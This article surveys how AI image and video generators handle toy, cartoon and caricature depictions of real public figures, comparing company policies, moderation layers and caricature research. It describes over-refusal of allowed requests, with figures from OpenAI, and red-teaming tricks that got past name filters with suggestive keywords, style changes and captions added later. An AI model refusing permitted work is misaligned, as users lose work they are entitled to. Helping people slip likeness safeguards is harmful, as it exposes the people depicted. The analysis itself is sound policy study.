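# Cartoon, toy and caricature depictions of real public figures in AI image and video generators

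## How image generators handle requests for real people

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written request (the prompt), an uploaded image, or both. A video generator produces video in the same way, often with sound. People make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

Companies that run image generators limit what users may do with a real person's face. Many of these limits grew out of worry about fake photographs. But users can just as easily ask for a plastic toy of a president or a newspaper caricature of a chancellor, which nobody would mistake for a photograph. Several companies wrote their rules mainly with photographs in mind, so it is unclear whether the rules cover toys and caricatures, or whether they should.

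A public figure is a person widely known through politics, entertainment, business or the news. Companies and courts define the term differently. A head of government is a public figure under any definition, but a shopkeeper whose video went viral last week may not be. A likeness is any representation that lets people identify a particular real person, and it need not be a face. For its video app Sora, OpenAI counted voice as well as appearance (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). A photorealistic likeness could pass for a photograph or camera footage, while a stylised depiction, such as a cartoon, toy figure, puppet or painting, visibly could not. A caricature is a stylised depiction that exaggerates a person's distinctive features.

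Providers restrict likenesses for two reasons that people often confuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document setting out the model's risks and safeguards, cited both misinformation and "consent and misrepresentation". A picture misinforms only if somebody believes it, but a person may object to appearing in a scene even when it is obviously unreal. Depicting a prime minister as a plastic-brick figure therefore removes most of the concern about misinformation but does not reduce the concern about consent.

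### OpenAI's rules from 2023 to Sora 2

OpenAI's published system cards show that it has changed its policy on public figures more than once. DALL·E 3, the image model it added to ChatGPT in October 2023, had the strictest rule. In an early trial of more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI had found about 3,500 images containing public figures. The early model sometimes drew one when the user had asked only for "a famous pop-star". Before launch, the company added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished images, meant to keep public figures out altogether.

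That rule applied regardless of style. One request in the card was for a digital painting of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey. ChatGPT replaced his name with "a professional basketball player" and kept the painting style.

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model, and dropped the general ban. Under OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could generate images of adult public figures from a text prompt, and public figures who objected could opt out. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of underage public figures, and violent, hateful or erotic material that broke its general policies. It said it hoped to allow uses such as satirical and political speech. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) as a move away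 from "blanket refusals" towards preventing real-world harm. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called the policy much more permissive than the one for DALL·E.

OpenAI kept a stricter rule for photographs than for text prompts. By July 2025, its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited users from editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent, while users could type a politician's name into a prompt without anyone's consent.

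For video, OpenAI returned to a ban with an exception for consent. Its *Sora 2 System Card*, published in September 2025, ruled out making videos of public figures from text and blocked real people in general, unless they had agreed through cameos, a feature that let people add their likeness to the app and control who could use it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reported that Sora 2 at first allowed deceased celebrities. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after some users had made "disrespectful depictions" of him, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Blocks Users From Making AI Videos of Martin Luther King Jr*. The company acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, a principle that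 applies whether or not a video looks real.

Sora is unavailable, though it may return. On March 24, 2026, one day after OpenAI restated its ban on depicting public figures without their consent, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company would close Sora, which used a lot of computing power. The app and website shut on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said access for outside software would end on September 24. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a possible return. According to 杨's (2026) summary of that report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that would sell it as a tool for film-makers, but the two sides had not settled terms. In November, OpenAI's launch page, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), still carried a notice that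 the product was unavailable. Sora's rules therefore matter as a precedent, while current questions concern still images in ChatGPT and other companies' products.

### The layers of checking

OpenAI uses software to apply its rules in several stages, each of which works on different material. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes these stages in detail for a recent model, though the company's developer pages already list version 2.6. The stages' differences can be seen in how they would handle a harmless request for a toy-brick figure of a sitting prime minister signing papers at a desk, assuming the March 2025 rule, which allows depictions of adult public figures, is in force.

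A language model checks the request first. In the 2025 version this was ChatGPT itself, which could decline to call the image generator; the 2026 card describes checks by language models before the request goes any further. The model has only text to judge: the name, the words "toy-brick figure", the desk, and perhaps earlier messages that hint at a purpose. It should let the request through. Style can already affect the decision, because a toy-brick figure cannot be a convincing fake, while a press photograph could be. A model that considers the risk of deception may therefore allow the toy and refuse the photograph, but one that reacts only to the name will treat them alike. DALL·E 3 worked in the second way. ChatGPT turned a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach into one for "a political leader", and would presumably have removed the prime minister's name too.

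The next check is on the prompt as it reaches the image system. The crudest form is a blocklist, which matches names regardless of the style requested. A classifier, a program that sorts material into categories such as "violent" or "allowed", can assess the whole prompt. A request for the prime minister at his desk contains nothing for it to flag.

Both forms depend on the words the user chooses. Red teamers, the testers whom a company asks to attack its own system, got DALL·E 3 to depict public figures by typing key words that suggested the person without the name. They also found that changing the style could get a misleading scene past a refusal or make it more believable. They asked for grainy security-camera footage, which made the image more realistic, whereas a toy style makes it less realistic.

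Any picture the user uploads goes through a further check. If the user uploads a press photograph of the prime minister and asks for a toy-brick version, the upload contains a real face, so the edit needs his consent under the July 2025 policy. If the user instead uploads a snapshot of a toy-brick prime minister in a shop window and asks for a desk to go with it, a check for photographic people would detect no one, even though the toy depicts the same person.

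OpenAI built such a check in 2025, mainly to protect children. It sorted each upload into one of three classes: photorealistic adult, photorealistic child, or no photorealistic person. The toy belongs in the third class. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, some of them non-photorealistic, the classifier found 99% of the photorealistic people. About 10% of the images it flagged contained no photorealistic person, so a very lifelike figurine might still set it off. The 2026 system also analyses the upload and the prompt together, to catch an innocent picture paired with a malicious instruction.

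The last check examines the finished picture before the user gets it. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, trained to judge images and text against its policies. This is the only check that can examine the rendered face and the complete scene, including anything the image model added unasked. This matters even when a name was removed at an earlier stage, because the early DALL·E 3 sometimes drew the celebrity anyway. In the brick prime minister example, the picture shows a yellow head with two dots for eyes, a printed smile and some moulded hair, along with a desk and a flag. Under the 2025 rule, the safety model need not identify him, because the scene would be allowed whoever it showed. Under a rule against all public figures, it would have to recognise him from that simplified face.

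The stages catch many of the same images, but not all, which is why it helps to have several. For the previous model, Images 2.0, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) reported a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images of every kind. Of 3,112 generated images, 685 broke the rules. The check on finished images caught 87.3% of those and the check on prompts caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, because the prompt check stopped 60 images that the image check had missed. In the model's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, far fewer images broke the rules, but the two checks together caught only 87.5% of those that did. These results pool all policies, from violence to extremism, so they show how the checks combine but are little evidence of how well they work on images of public figures, especially toy versions.

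### Coverage gaps, enforcement gaps and over-refusal

When a harmful picture of a public figure gets through, the fault may lie in the rule or in the checking.

A coverage gap occurs when the written rule does not apply to the picture. At launch, Sora 2 restricted uploads that featured "a photorealistic person". If a user had uploaded a hand-drawn cartoon of a senator pocketing a bribe she never took and asked for an animation, even a flawless classifier would have accepted the cartoon, because the restriction did not extend to drawings. Sora 2 also had a broader ban on real people, which might have stopped the video. A provider with only the upload rule would have had no grounds to stop it.

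Checks can miss pictures that an image generator's rules forbid. OpenAI tested the launch version of DALL·E 3 on 500 prompts from its trial that had seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system refused another 29.0%. Most of the rest gave images without a public figure, but about 0.7% still produced one, although the rule allowed none. The true figure may be somewhat higher for stylised pictures, because OpenAI's evaluation began with a classifier that decided whether an image contained a face. The classifier could have missed a face made of bricks or a few pen strokes, which would then have gone uncounted.

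Enforcement gaps and coverage gaps need different fixes. Better recognition software closes an enforcement gap, but a coverage gap requires an addition to the policy. A tester who obtains a demeaning toy figure of a president has to read the policy to know which kind of gap they have found. If the figure is harmless and the policy allows it, there is no gap of either kind.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, blocking a request that the provider's own rules allow. ChatGPT would have made this error if it had turned down the brick prime minister in April 2025. OpenAI measured over-refusal when it launched the 4o generator, using thousands of conversations from red teamers. With the prompt and output checks alone, the system scored 0.941 for not refusing allowed requests (a perfect score is 1). Adding refusals by the chat model lowered that score to 0.856, while the score for avoiding unsafe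 output rose only from 0.955 to 0.971. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the score on allowed requests fell more, from 0.917 to 0.795.

Ordinary users would have noticed this much less. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, the score for allowed requests fell only from 0.996 to 0.993. The extra refusals fell mostly on requests close to breaking a rule, as mocking pictures of politicians often are. OpenAI said in the same card that it had difficulty establishing the boundary between bullying and self-deprecating humour.

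## Company rules and the word "photorealistic"

Whether a cartoon of a politician breaks a company's rules depends on whether the company restricts realistic pictures, deceptive ones, offensive ones, or any picture of a real person. Most companies use more than one of these restrictions, often in separate documents that are not quite consistent.

The cartoon of a senator pocketing a bribe she never took is a useful test of each rule. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but her voters would recognise her, and it shows her committing a crime.

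### Rules about realistic pictures

Google sells software developers access to its image models through its cloud service, and it publishes a list of the filters that can block their requests. Google Cloud's undated image documentation defines the target of the "Celebrity" filter as "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity". The filter has separate error codes for prompts and finished images, so the definition applies to both. An ink drawing of a senator is not photorealistic, so under Google's wording the request should pass, and so should the image if the model follows the prompt.

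The equivalent filter for Veo, Google's video model, rejects requests for "a photorealistic representation of a prominent person", according to Google Cloud's video documentation, also undated. "Prominent person" describes a senator better than "celebrity" does, but the definition still doesn't cover an animated cartoon of her. Google also keeps an allowlist for this feature, which suggests some approved customers can make realistic videos of prominent people.

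Google could have defined the filter more widely. Its "Child" filter for images detects "child content" without mentioning realism, and its "People/Face" filter detects any person or face when the developer's settings exclude them. However, the combined code for "Celebrity or child" does include the word "photorealistic". The filters for hate, sexual content and violence do not depend on realism either, and Google runs all three on both prompts and images. A cartoon of the senator naked or beheaded could trigger one of them, but the bribe cartoon contains nothing of that kind. Google lists no category for harassment, insults or false accusations. The closest is "Toxic", which checks only the text of the prompt.

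Google's written policy prohibits more than its filters block. All users of the cloud service must follow Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed on December 17, 2024. It forbids content in any style that facilitates "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others". Taken literally, the ban on insults would rule out a good deal of political caricature. The ban on impersonation is narrower because it applies only to someone who hides the impersonation "in order to deceive", which someone who makes an obvious cartoon does not do. A separate, undated Google page about enforcement lists "using someone's image without their consent" among its examples of misuse, also without reference to style.

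Google, then, has a rule that arguably forbids the bribe cartoon but no filter designed to catch it. Google may not want to close this enforcement gap. Its policy allows exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. Google also mentioned journalistic uses when it announced these exceptions, but the word "journalistic" does not appear in the policy. A newspaper cartoonist could plausibly claim the artistic exception but cannot count on getting it, because Google says only that it "may" make exceptions.

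Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, uses cartoons as a safeguard. According to its undated help page *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?*, if the system has moderate confidence that a user wants an image of a public figure, it automatically changes the request to a stylised or artistic picture. This is meant to prevent photorealistic images of public figures while still "blending artistic elements with recognizable features". A user who types a president's name and "press photograph" may therefore receive a cartoon of the president. The page does not cover what the system does when its confidence is high.

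Stability AI allows images of real people but not photorealistic ones, which is almost the reverse of what OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. When a tester asked ChatGPT for a painting of LeBron James, it kept the painting but left out James.

The two methods protect different people. If a user requested a photograph of the senator taking a bribe, OpenAI's method would keep her out of the scene, while Stability AI's would leave her recognisable but stop viewers from mistaking the scene for a real event. Stability AI's method is arguably a better remedy for deception than a refusal, since the user still gets a picture and can use it to make a political point. But it doesn't help a senator who objects to the scene itself, or prevent a user from mocking her with a cartoon.

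Stability AI's method can also affect people who aren't asking for a public figure. The system acts on suspected requests for public figures, so someone who asks for a realistic portrait of an unknown man who shares an actor's name could get a cartoon.

### OpenAI's likeness clause

OpenAI's main rule on likeness depends more on deception than on realism. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid using "someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

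OpenAI uses the word "including" to introduce the photorealistic image as one example of a likeness, so a cartoon or toy figure of the senator is also a likeness as long as people can tell who it is. If OpenAI had written "someone's photorealistic image or voice", the clause would not have covered cartoons.

The closing phrase then limits the ban, for every kind of likeness, to uses that could confuse authenticity, a term OpenAI does not define. If "authenticity" means whether a picture is a genuine photograph, hardly any cartoon could confuse it. Legal definitions of a deepfake (roughly, AI-made media that falsely appears to be an authentic record) often have the same limit. On this reading, the clause allows the bribe cartoon and nearly all other cartoons, even though one word earlier in the clause extends it to cartoons.

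"Authenticity" could also mean whether the person had anything to do with the picture. Suppose a company sells a plastic figure of a singer in a box with her signature printed on it. No buyer would think the figure was a photograph, but many would assume she had approved it. Microsoft's undated code of conduct for business customers distinguishes these two kinds of confusion. It requires customers to disclose AI-made material so that nobody wrongly believes it is authentic or, without the person's consent, "attributable to a specific individual". If OpenAI also means both kinds, its clause covers fake endorsements in any style. It still wouldn't cover the bribe cartoon, because nobody would think the senator had approved the drawing.

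Because the clause mentions voice, it can apply to a video even when the picture alone could deceive nobody. Viewers can see that an animated puppet of the senator isn't real, but if it speaks in a convincing copy of her voice, they may believe that she recorded the words.

The clause probably predates the current version of the policy, since OpenAI's summary of its latest revision mentions model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security, but not likeness.

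Several other rules in the same policy apply to images in any style. Users may not use OpenAI's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", for non-consensual intimate content, or for political campaigning. The campaigning rule is the easiest to apply to a cartoon, because the picture's tone and the person's consent don't matter. A candidate who generates a flattering toy-brick figure of herself for a campaign leaflet breaks the rule, and so does a rival who uses the bribe cartoon in an advertisement.

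Defamation is harder to judge. It generally means publishing a false claim of fact that damages someone's reputation, and disputes over cartoons are often entirely about whether the cartoonist is making such a claim or only joking.

Harassment depends on what the user does with the picture. OpenAI's guidance of July 22, 2025, says that users may not create images "as means to impersonate, harass, intimidate, or otherwise harm" the person shown. Software that examines only the finished image cannot determine whether a toy figure of the senator is a harmless present for her staff or the fiftieth unwanted picture a stalker has sent her.

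OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, contain a much stricter rule. Users need "express consent and all necessary rights" before they use "Visual Capabilities" to copy anyone's likeness. The rule has no condition about realism or deception, so it covers caricatures as well as photographs. However, OpenAI defines "Visual Capabilities" in terms of its models' ability to accept images and videos as input, so the rule seems to govern pictures that users upload, not names that they type.

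This matches the division OpenAI made in 2025 between edited pictures and typed names. A cartoonist who types a senator's name needs no consent under the likeness clause, because a caricature does not confuse viewers about what is authentic. If the same cartoonist uploads a press photograph of the senator to get the nose right, the service terms require the senator's express consent, even if the two drawings come out almost the same.

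OpenAI's former rule for video was simpler. *Video generation with Sora*, a developer guide that the company now keeps only as a historical record, stated that "Real people—including public figures—cannot be generated". Here too "including" introduces an example, but no closing phrase narrows the ban, so the rule banned both a felt puppet of the senator and fake news footage of her. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that it had made its policies for Sora tighter than those for still images partly because of Sora's "greater realism", although the rule applied to unrealistic videos too. The rule lost its practical effect when Sora closed.

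### Rules about offensive or damaging pictures

The image-generation company Midjourney does not mention realism in its rules on real people. Its undated *Community Guidelines* ban "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" as part of a wider rule against offensive content. They also ban pictures of real people, famous or not, that someone could use to "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm", so a picture can be forbidden because of what somebody else might do with it later.

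The bribe cartoon probably breaks the first of these rules and may well break the second. Political cartoonists often set out to inflame, and Midjourney has no exception for them. The word "inflammatory" also gives public figures a protection that Midjourney does not explicitly give other people. By contrast, the law in many countries expects politicians to tolerate more criticism than private citizens. Midjourney separately forbids images for political campaigns and images meant to mislead.

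These rules apply to private images as well as shared ones. Midjourney also warns users that a prompt may break the rules even if its automatic checks let it through. Being able to make an inflammatory caricature there therefore does not show that the rules allow it.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, borrows much of its wording from the law. Effective August 14, 2026, it prohibits "Depicting a person in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". False light is a legal claim in parts of the United States against someone who publicly presents a person in a misleading and highly offensive way. Either a drawing or a fake photograph of a senator taking a bribe she never took could defame her and portray her in a false light.

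The policy's wording also supports a narrower reading. SpaceXSI lists defamation and false light as examples of violating a person's privacy or "right to publicity" (roughly, a person's right to control how others exploit their identity), and it puts that whole list under the instruction "Comply with the law". On the narrower reading, the examples cover only unlawful pictures, so a cartoon that a court would protect as political comment does not break the rule. If the examples also cover lawful pictures, SpaceXSI forbids some cartoons that the law allows.

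SpaceXSI's rules on sexual images are clearer. It forbids "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", which includes drawn likenesses. It also forbids altering a real person's image or likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". A caricature that ridicules a president by showing him naked might not be pornographic, but it would probably break the second rule if the user made it from a photograph. Only SpaceXSI's ban on impersonation requires deception.

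Meta, which owns Instagram, has described its limits in similar terms. In July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image model that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by tagging the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders who objected had to opt out, and that Meta did not notify them when somebody used their likeness. Meta defended the tool by pointing to protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people". That phrase isn't limited to realistic imagery, so a toy soldier version of the senator being shot should count as violent.

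The phrase also leaves out harmless pictures that a person does not want, and many of the critics had these in mind. The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" for any use of a name, image or likeness. Meta withdrew the feature three days after its launch, according to the law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). The withdrawal ended tagging but was not a general ban on pictures of public figures.

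Meta had said a year earlier that it allowed such pictures. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that "Like others, we permit the generation of images containing public figures", but that Meta's policies were intended to prohibit nude, intimate or sexually suggestive ones. He was responding to Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, about chatbots on Meta's services that posed as celebrities. Some of these chatbots had produced photorealistic pictures of their namesakes in lingerie, according to the version that the Taipei Times (2025) printed on September 1. Stone blamed Meta's failures to enforce its own policies.

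Stone also told Reuters that the celebrity chatbots were acceptable so long as Meta had labelled them as parodies, but Reuters found that some had no label. A parody label can keep users from believing they are talking to the real singer, but it does not make a picture of her less sexual.

Microsoft's rules for Bing Image Creator, its free image tool, also focus on how a picture treats people. The tool's undated content policy prohibits content that targets anyone with "insults, degrading or demeaning images" and does not mention realism. A separate rule covers content that is both intentionally deceptive and likely to harm the public interest. The bribe cartoon is more likely to break the rule on degrading images than the one on deception, because viewers can see that it is a drawing.

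Bing Image Creator lets users choose between one of Microsoft's own models and two from OpenAI, DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. The same request to GPT-4o can come under different rules depending on where the user types it. ChatGPT's rules concern harassment, defamation and confusion about authenticity, while on Bing a picture can break the policy just by being demeaning.

Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* for Image Creator, also undated, requires consent too: users may upload pictures of people only if those people agree. Microsoft also promises not to identify any faces in the uploads, so it can hardly check whether a senator in a picture has consented. The rule therefore depends largely on the user's honesty.

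Microsoft also set a realism test in an earlier version of the same page, where it said its Bing Video Creator would not accept "images of realistic faces." That rule would have excluded a photograph of the senator but might have allowed one of her felt puppet.

### Adobe and rules about identity

Adobe's general guidelines for its AI tools resemble those of other companies. In an undated version, Adobe forbids spreading "misleading, fraudulent, or deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm", violating people's privacy, and impersonating them. In undated guidelines for its marketing software, Adobe also forbids content that violates publicity rights. A company that sells to advertisers has good reason to forbid this, because a cartoon of an actor on a cereal box can lead to a legal claim just as a photograph can.

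The same commercial concern seems to explain a stricter limit in Firefly, Adobe's AI generator. On December 25, 2025, an Adobe community manager, droopydog500 (2025), told a user that Firefly "will not generate videos from images that contain the likeness of famous people" because its output should be "commercially safe". This means that a business can use the output without becoming liable for copyright or trademark problems. A forum post is weaker evidence than a published policy, and this one covers only videos made from images. But it contains no exception for cartoons, and a business that wants to avoid lawsuits would have little reason to want one.

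Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated on June 11, 2026, bars contributors to Adobe Stock, the company's marketplace for pictures, from referring to "real known people" in the prompts, titles or keywords of AI-generated submissions. The rule is based on identity, so it applies whether the picture is realistic, flattering or funny.

Adobe may accept photographs, illustrations and vector drawings that refer to a real person as "illustrative editorial" content, a category for pictures that illustrate a subject and do not advertise a product, but this exception excludes AI-generated pictures. An illustrator who draws the bribe cartoon by hand could therefore offer it to Adobe Stock with the senator's name in the title, subject to Adobe's other guidelines, but Adobe will not take the same cartoon if she makes it with an AI generator and names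 the senator in the prompt.

The rule covers names and references, which leaves an obvious gap. A contributor who generates a recognisable image of a senator by describing her hair, glasses and trademark red coat has arguably kept her name out of the prompt, although Adobe could still argue that the description "references" her.

### How the rules compare

Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and SpaceXSI do not mention satire in the policies discussed here, and neither does Microsoft in its policy for Image Creator. OpenAI said in a system card that it hoped to leave room for satire, but its usage policies make no exception for it. A human or automated moderator working only from these policies will find rules against harassment and defamation but none that protect ridicule.

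The table shows what each rule depends on and how it would probably treat the bribe cartoon. "Identity" means the rule applies because the picture shows a particular real person, and "offence" covers insulting, sexual, violent and defamatory treatment.

| Rule | Date | Depends on | The bribe cartoon | Satire or parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, "Celebrity" filter for images | Undated | Identity and realism | Outside the filter | Not mentioned |
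| Google Cloud, "Celebrity" filter for video | Undated | Identity and realism | Outside the filter, even if animated | Not mentioned |
| Google, general AI policy | December 17, 2024 | Offence; deception for impersonation | Arguably forbidden as an insult | Not mentioned, but artistic exceptions are possible |
| Stability AI, automatic stylising | Undated | Identity and realism | Allowed, and a possible result of asking for a photograph | Not mentioned |
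| OpenAI, likeness clause | November 20, 2026 | Identity and deception | Probably allowed | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, harassment, defamation and campaigning | November 20, 2026 | Offence; political use | Forbidden in a campaign, otherwise unclear | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, service terms | November 13, 2026 | Identity, apparently for uploads only | Forbidden without consent if made from an uploaded photograph | Not mentioned |
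| Midjourney, community guidelines | Undated | Offence; deception in separate rules | Probably forbidden as inflammatory | Not mentioned |
| SpaceXSI, acceptable use policy | August 14, 2026 | Offence; deception for impersonation | Forbidden if defamatory or a false light | Not mentioned |
| Meta, statements to Reuters and Axios | By September 1, 2025; July 2026 | Offence | Forbidden if defamatory | Labelled parody accepted for chatbots |
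| Microsoft, Image Creator policy | Undated | Offence; deception in a separate rule | Probably forbidden as degrading | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, rule on uploads | Undated | Identity | Forbidden without consent if made from an uploaded photograph | Not mentioned |
| droopydog500, on Adobe Firefly video | December 25, 2025 | Identity | Not available as a video made from her picture | Not mentioned |
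| Adobe, Adobe Stock | June 11, 2026 | Identity | Forbidden if AI-made with her name in the prompt | Not mentioned; the editorial exception excludes AI images |

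## Why a stylised figure is recognisable and how automated checks can miss it

Google's "Celebrity" filter applies only to pictures that are photorealistic and that show a celebrity. Realism is separate from recognisability, which is how surely viewers can tell which real person a picture shows. The senator from the bribe cartoon gives an example of each combination:

| | Viewers can tell who it is | Viewers cannot tell who it is |
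|---|---|---|
| **Looks like a photograph** | A fake press photograph of the senator taking an envelope of cash | A photographic portrait of an invented woman in a grey suit |
| **Does not look like a photograph** | A caricature of the senator in her glasses and red coat | A plain toy-brick woman with a printed smile |

A check that tests only for realism would flag both pictures in the top row, including the one of the woman who does not exist. It would miss the senator in the bottom row because it would pass both pictures there.

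Both properties come in degrees, and recognisability also depends on who is looking. The red coat alone might identify the senator to her own voters, but viewers abroad might not recognise her even in a good photograph. Software can't determine from a picture who will see it.

### How people recognise a caricature

A caricature deliberately distorts a face's proportions, yet people often recognise it at once. One explanation is that people remember a face partly by how it differs from an average face. A caricature exaggerates those differences, so it keeps the information viewers use to recognise the person.

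Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, tested this idea with a computer program that Brennan had written. The program represents a face as 37 lines running through 169 points, which an operator traces from a photograph. It then lines the drawing up with an average face of the same sex and exaggerates every difference between the two by the same proportion. If a point in the drawing lies at position x and the matching point in the average face lies at n, the caricature moves the point to

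x + k(x − n)

where k is the degree of exaggeration. Suppose a man's chin extends 4 millimetres lower than the average chin. A 50% caricature (k = 0.5) extends it 6 millimetres lower. A negative k produces an "anticaricature", which is closer to the average face, so at k = −0.5 the chin extends only 2 millimetres lower.

Twenty psychology graduate students at Stanford University tried to name 18 people from their department. Each student saw six faces as accurate line drawings, six as 50% caricatures and six as 50% anticaricatures, with up to a minute for each. Correct answers took an average of 3.2 seconds for a caricature, 6.4 seconds for an accurate drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature.

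The students named caricatures faster but not more accurately. They named 33% of the caricatures, 38% of the accurate drawings and 27% of the anticaricatures, and the differences could have been due to chance. Rhodes and colleagues thought the scores were low because the drawings had no shading and did not show hair colour or texture. One student, an amateur artist who often drew faces, named every caricature he saw but only half the anticaricatures.

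The students also ranked seven versions of each face by likeness. The versions they ranked first were exaggerated by about 16% on average. The nearest versions they saw were the accurate drawing and a 25% caricature, so the 16% figure is an estimate of where the best likeness would lie.

A second experiment found no such preference among twenty undergraduates who did not know the people drawn. They rated the drawings against photographs, which they either had in front of them or had just studied for a minute. The accurate drawings averaged 4.12 out of 7, the 25% anticaricatures 3.75 and the 25% caricatures 3.29. Exaggeration therefore seems to help mainly when viewers already know a face well, as most people know their own president's. A content moderator comparing a cartoon of an unfamiliar foreign minister with a press photograph is more like the undergraduates, and may well underestimate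 how easily people in the minister's country would recognise him.

Later findings differ on how much exaggeration helps recognition. *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures* reported three experiments, two with line drawings and one with photographic images, in which people recognised caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted pictures. Distinctive faces were easier to name overall, but they did not gain more from caricature than ordinary faces did, so a caricature can apparently work even for a politician without distinctive features. Rhodes summed up the evidence similarly in *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes*, writing that people recognise caricatures as well as accurate images, or better.

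Other studies suggest the opposite. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, distorted photographs of seven famous faces by 16%, 32% or 48%. Bülthoff and Zhao (2019), who studied memory for personally familiar faces, listed that work among several studies suggesting that memory weakens a face's distinctive features instead of exaggerating them. *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification* tested famous faces with 30% and 60% changes and found that people judged the plain photographs better likenesses than the caricatures.

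Most of this dispute is about whether a caricature is better than an accurate picture. For a safeguard, it matters only that people can still recognise a familiar face after someone exaggerates it, and the naming experiments support that. The experiments are less direct evidence about newspaper cartoons, because Brennan's program exaggerates everything equally, while a cartoonist might triple the size of the ears and leave out the chin.

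### The cues that survive in a toy

A toy-brick figure has almost no facial features to exaggerate. The same yellow head with two dots for eyes could represent many different people, so viewers have to identify the person from other cues.

Hair is probably the most useful of these cues, since a toy can reproduce its colour, which the drawings of 1987 lacked. Clothing can help in much the same way if a person dresses consistently, as the senator does. Posture also survives stylisation, because even a crude puppet can lean on a lectern or raise a fist in a familiar way. The setting narrows the possibilities further, particularly if only a few of the possible people would ever be there.

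These cues are much stronger in combination. Suppose one politician in ten has short grey hair, one in ten wears round glasses and one in ten regularly appears in a red coat. If the three traits are unrelated, one politician in a thousand has all of them, and the United States Senate has only a hundred members. A toy senator with the hair, glasses and coat would probably identify one woman, though no single detail would.

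A caption can settle any doubt about who a figure depicts. The Stanford students often failed to name a drawing, but Rhodes and colleagues noticed that they almost always saw the resemblance once they were told who it was. A nameplate on a toy's desk could have the same effect, and so could a name that the user types above the picture when posting it online, after the image generator has finished its checks. A generator can therefore produce a toy that looks anonymous until the user's caption identifies it as a real person.

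In video, a voice can identify a public figure even when the character's appearance does not. A felt puppet with button eyes may look like nobody in particular until it speaks with a senator's accent and repeats her best-known slogan.

### Two lawsuits over robots

American courts considered these cues in two disputes about robots, long before AI image generators existed. The judges had to explain in detail why a figure that was plainly a machine might still represent a particular person. The cases concern commercial uses under California law, so they do not settle what an image generator should allow.

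In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a Samsung magazine advertisement for video recorders. The advertisement showed a robot in a blond wig, an evening gown and large jewellery beside a game board that readers would recognise from *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show on which Vanna White turned the letters. A caption joked that the show would be the longest-running game show in 2012. Samsung and its advertising agency called this the "Vanna White" ad among themselves, but unlike the other celebrities in the campaign, White had neither agreed to it nor been paid.

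White sued partly under a California statute that forbids advertisers to use a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" without consent. The court rejected this claim because the robot had mechanical features and was not made to match her features. It did not decide when a caricature might count as a likeness.

White also relied on California's common-law right of publicity, which is separate from the statute. The Ninth Circuit held that this right protected a person's identity however an advertiser evoked it, and that a jury should hear the claim. It drew on earlier cases involving very different cues. A cigarette company had shown a racing driver's distinctive car, though his face was not visible. Ford had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler. A firm had sold portable toilets under the name "Here's Johnny", the phrase that introduced the television host Johnny Carson.

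The court accepted that each detail of Samsung's robot meant little alone. Many women have blond hair and wear long gowns, and some may turn letters while playing Scrabble, but only White did so on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. The judges also imagined an advertisement with a bald, dark-skinned robot dunking a basketball with its tongue hanging out, in a red uniform with the number 23 but no name. They thought any sports viewer would know the robot was meant to be Michael Jordan.

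White separately claimed that readers might think she endorsed the recorders, and the court sent that claim to a jury too. The robot could not pass for White, but the other celebrities in the campaign had been paid, so readers might have assumed she had been as well.

Judge Alarcon agreed with the other two judges about the statute but not about whether the advertisement used White's identity. He argued that the wig, gown and jewellery were common to many entertainers, and that the set belonged to a television show, not to her. He thought the robot portrayed White's job, which someone else could do. Yet he accepted that anyone who saw the advertisement "would be reminded of Vanna White". His disagreement with the majority was over whether reminding viewers of a woman is the same as depicting her.

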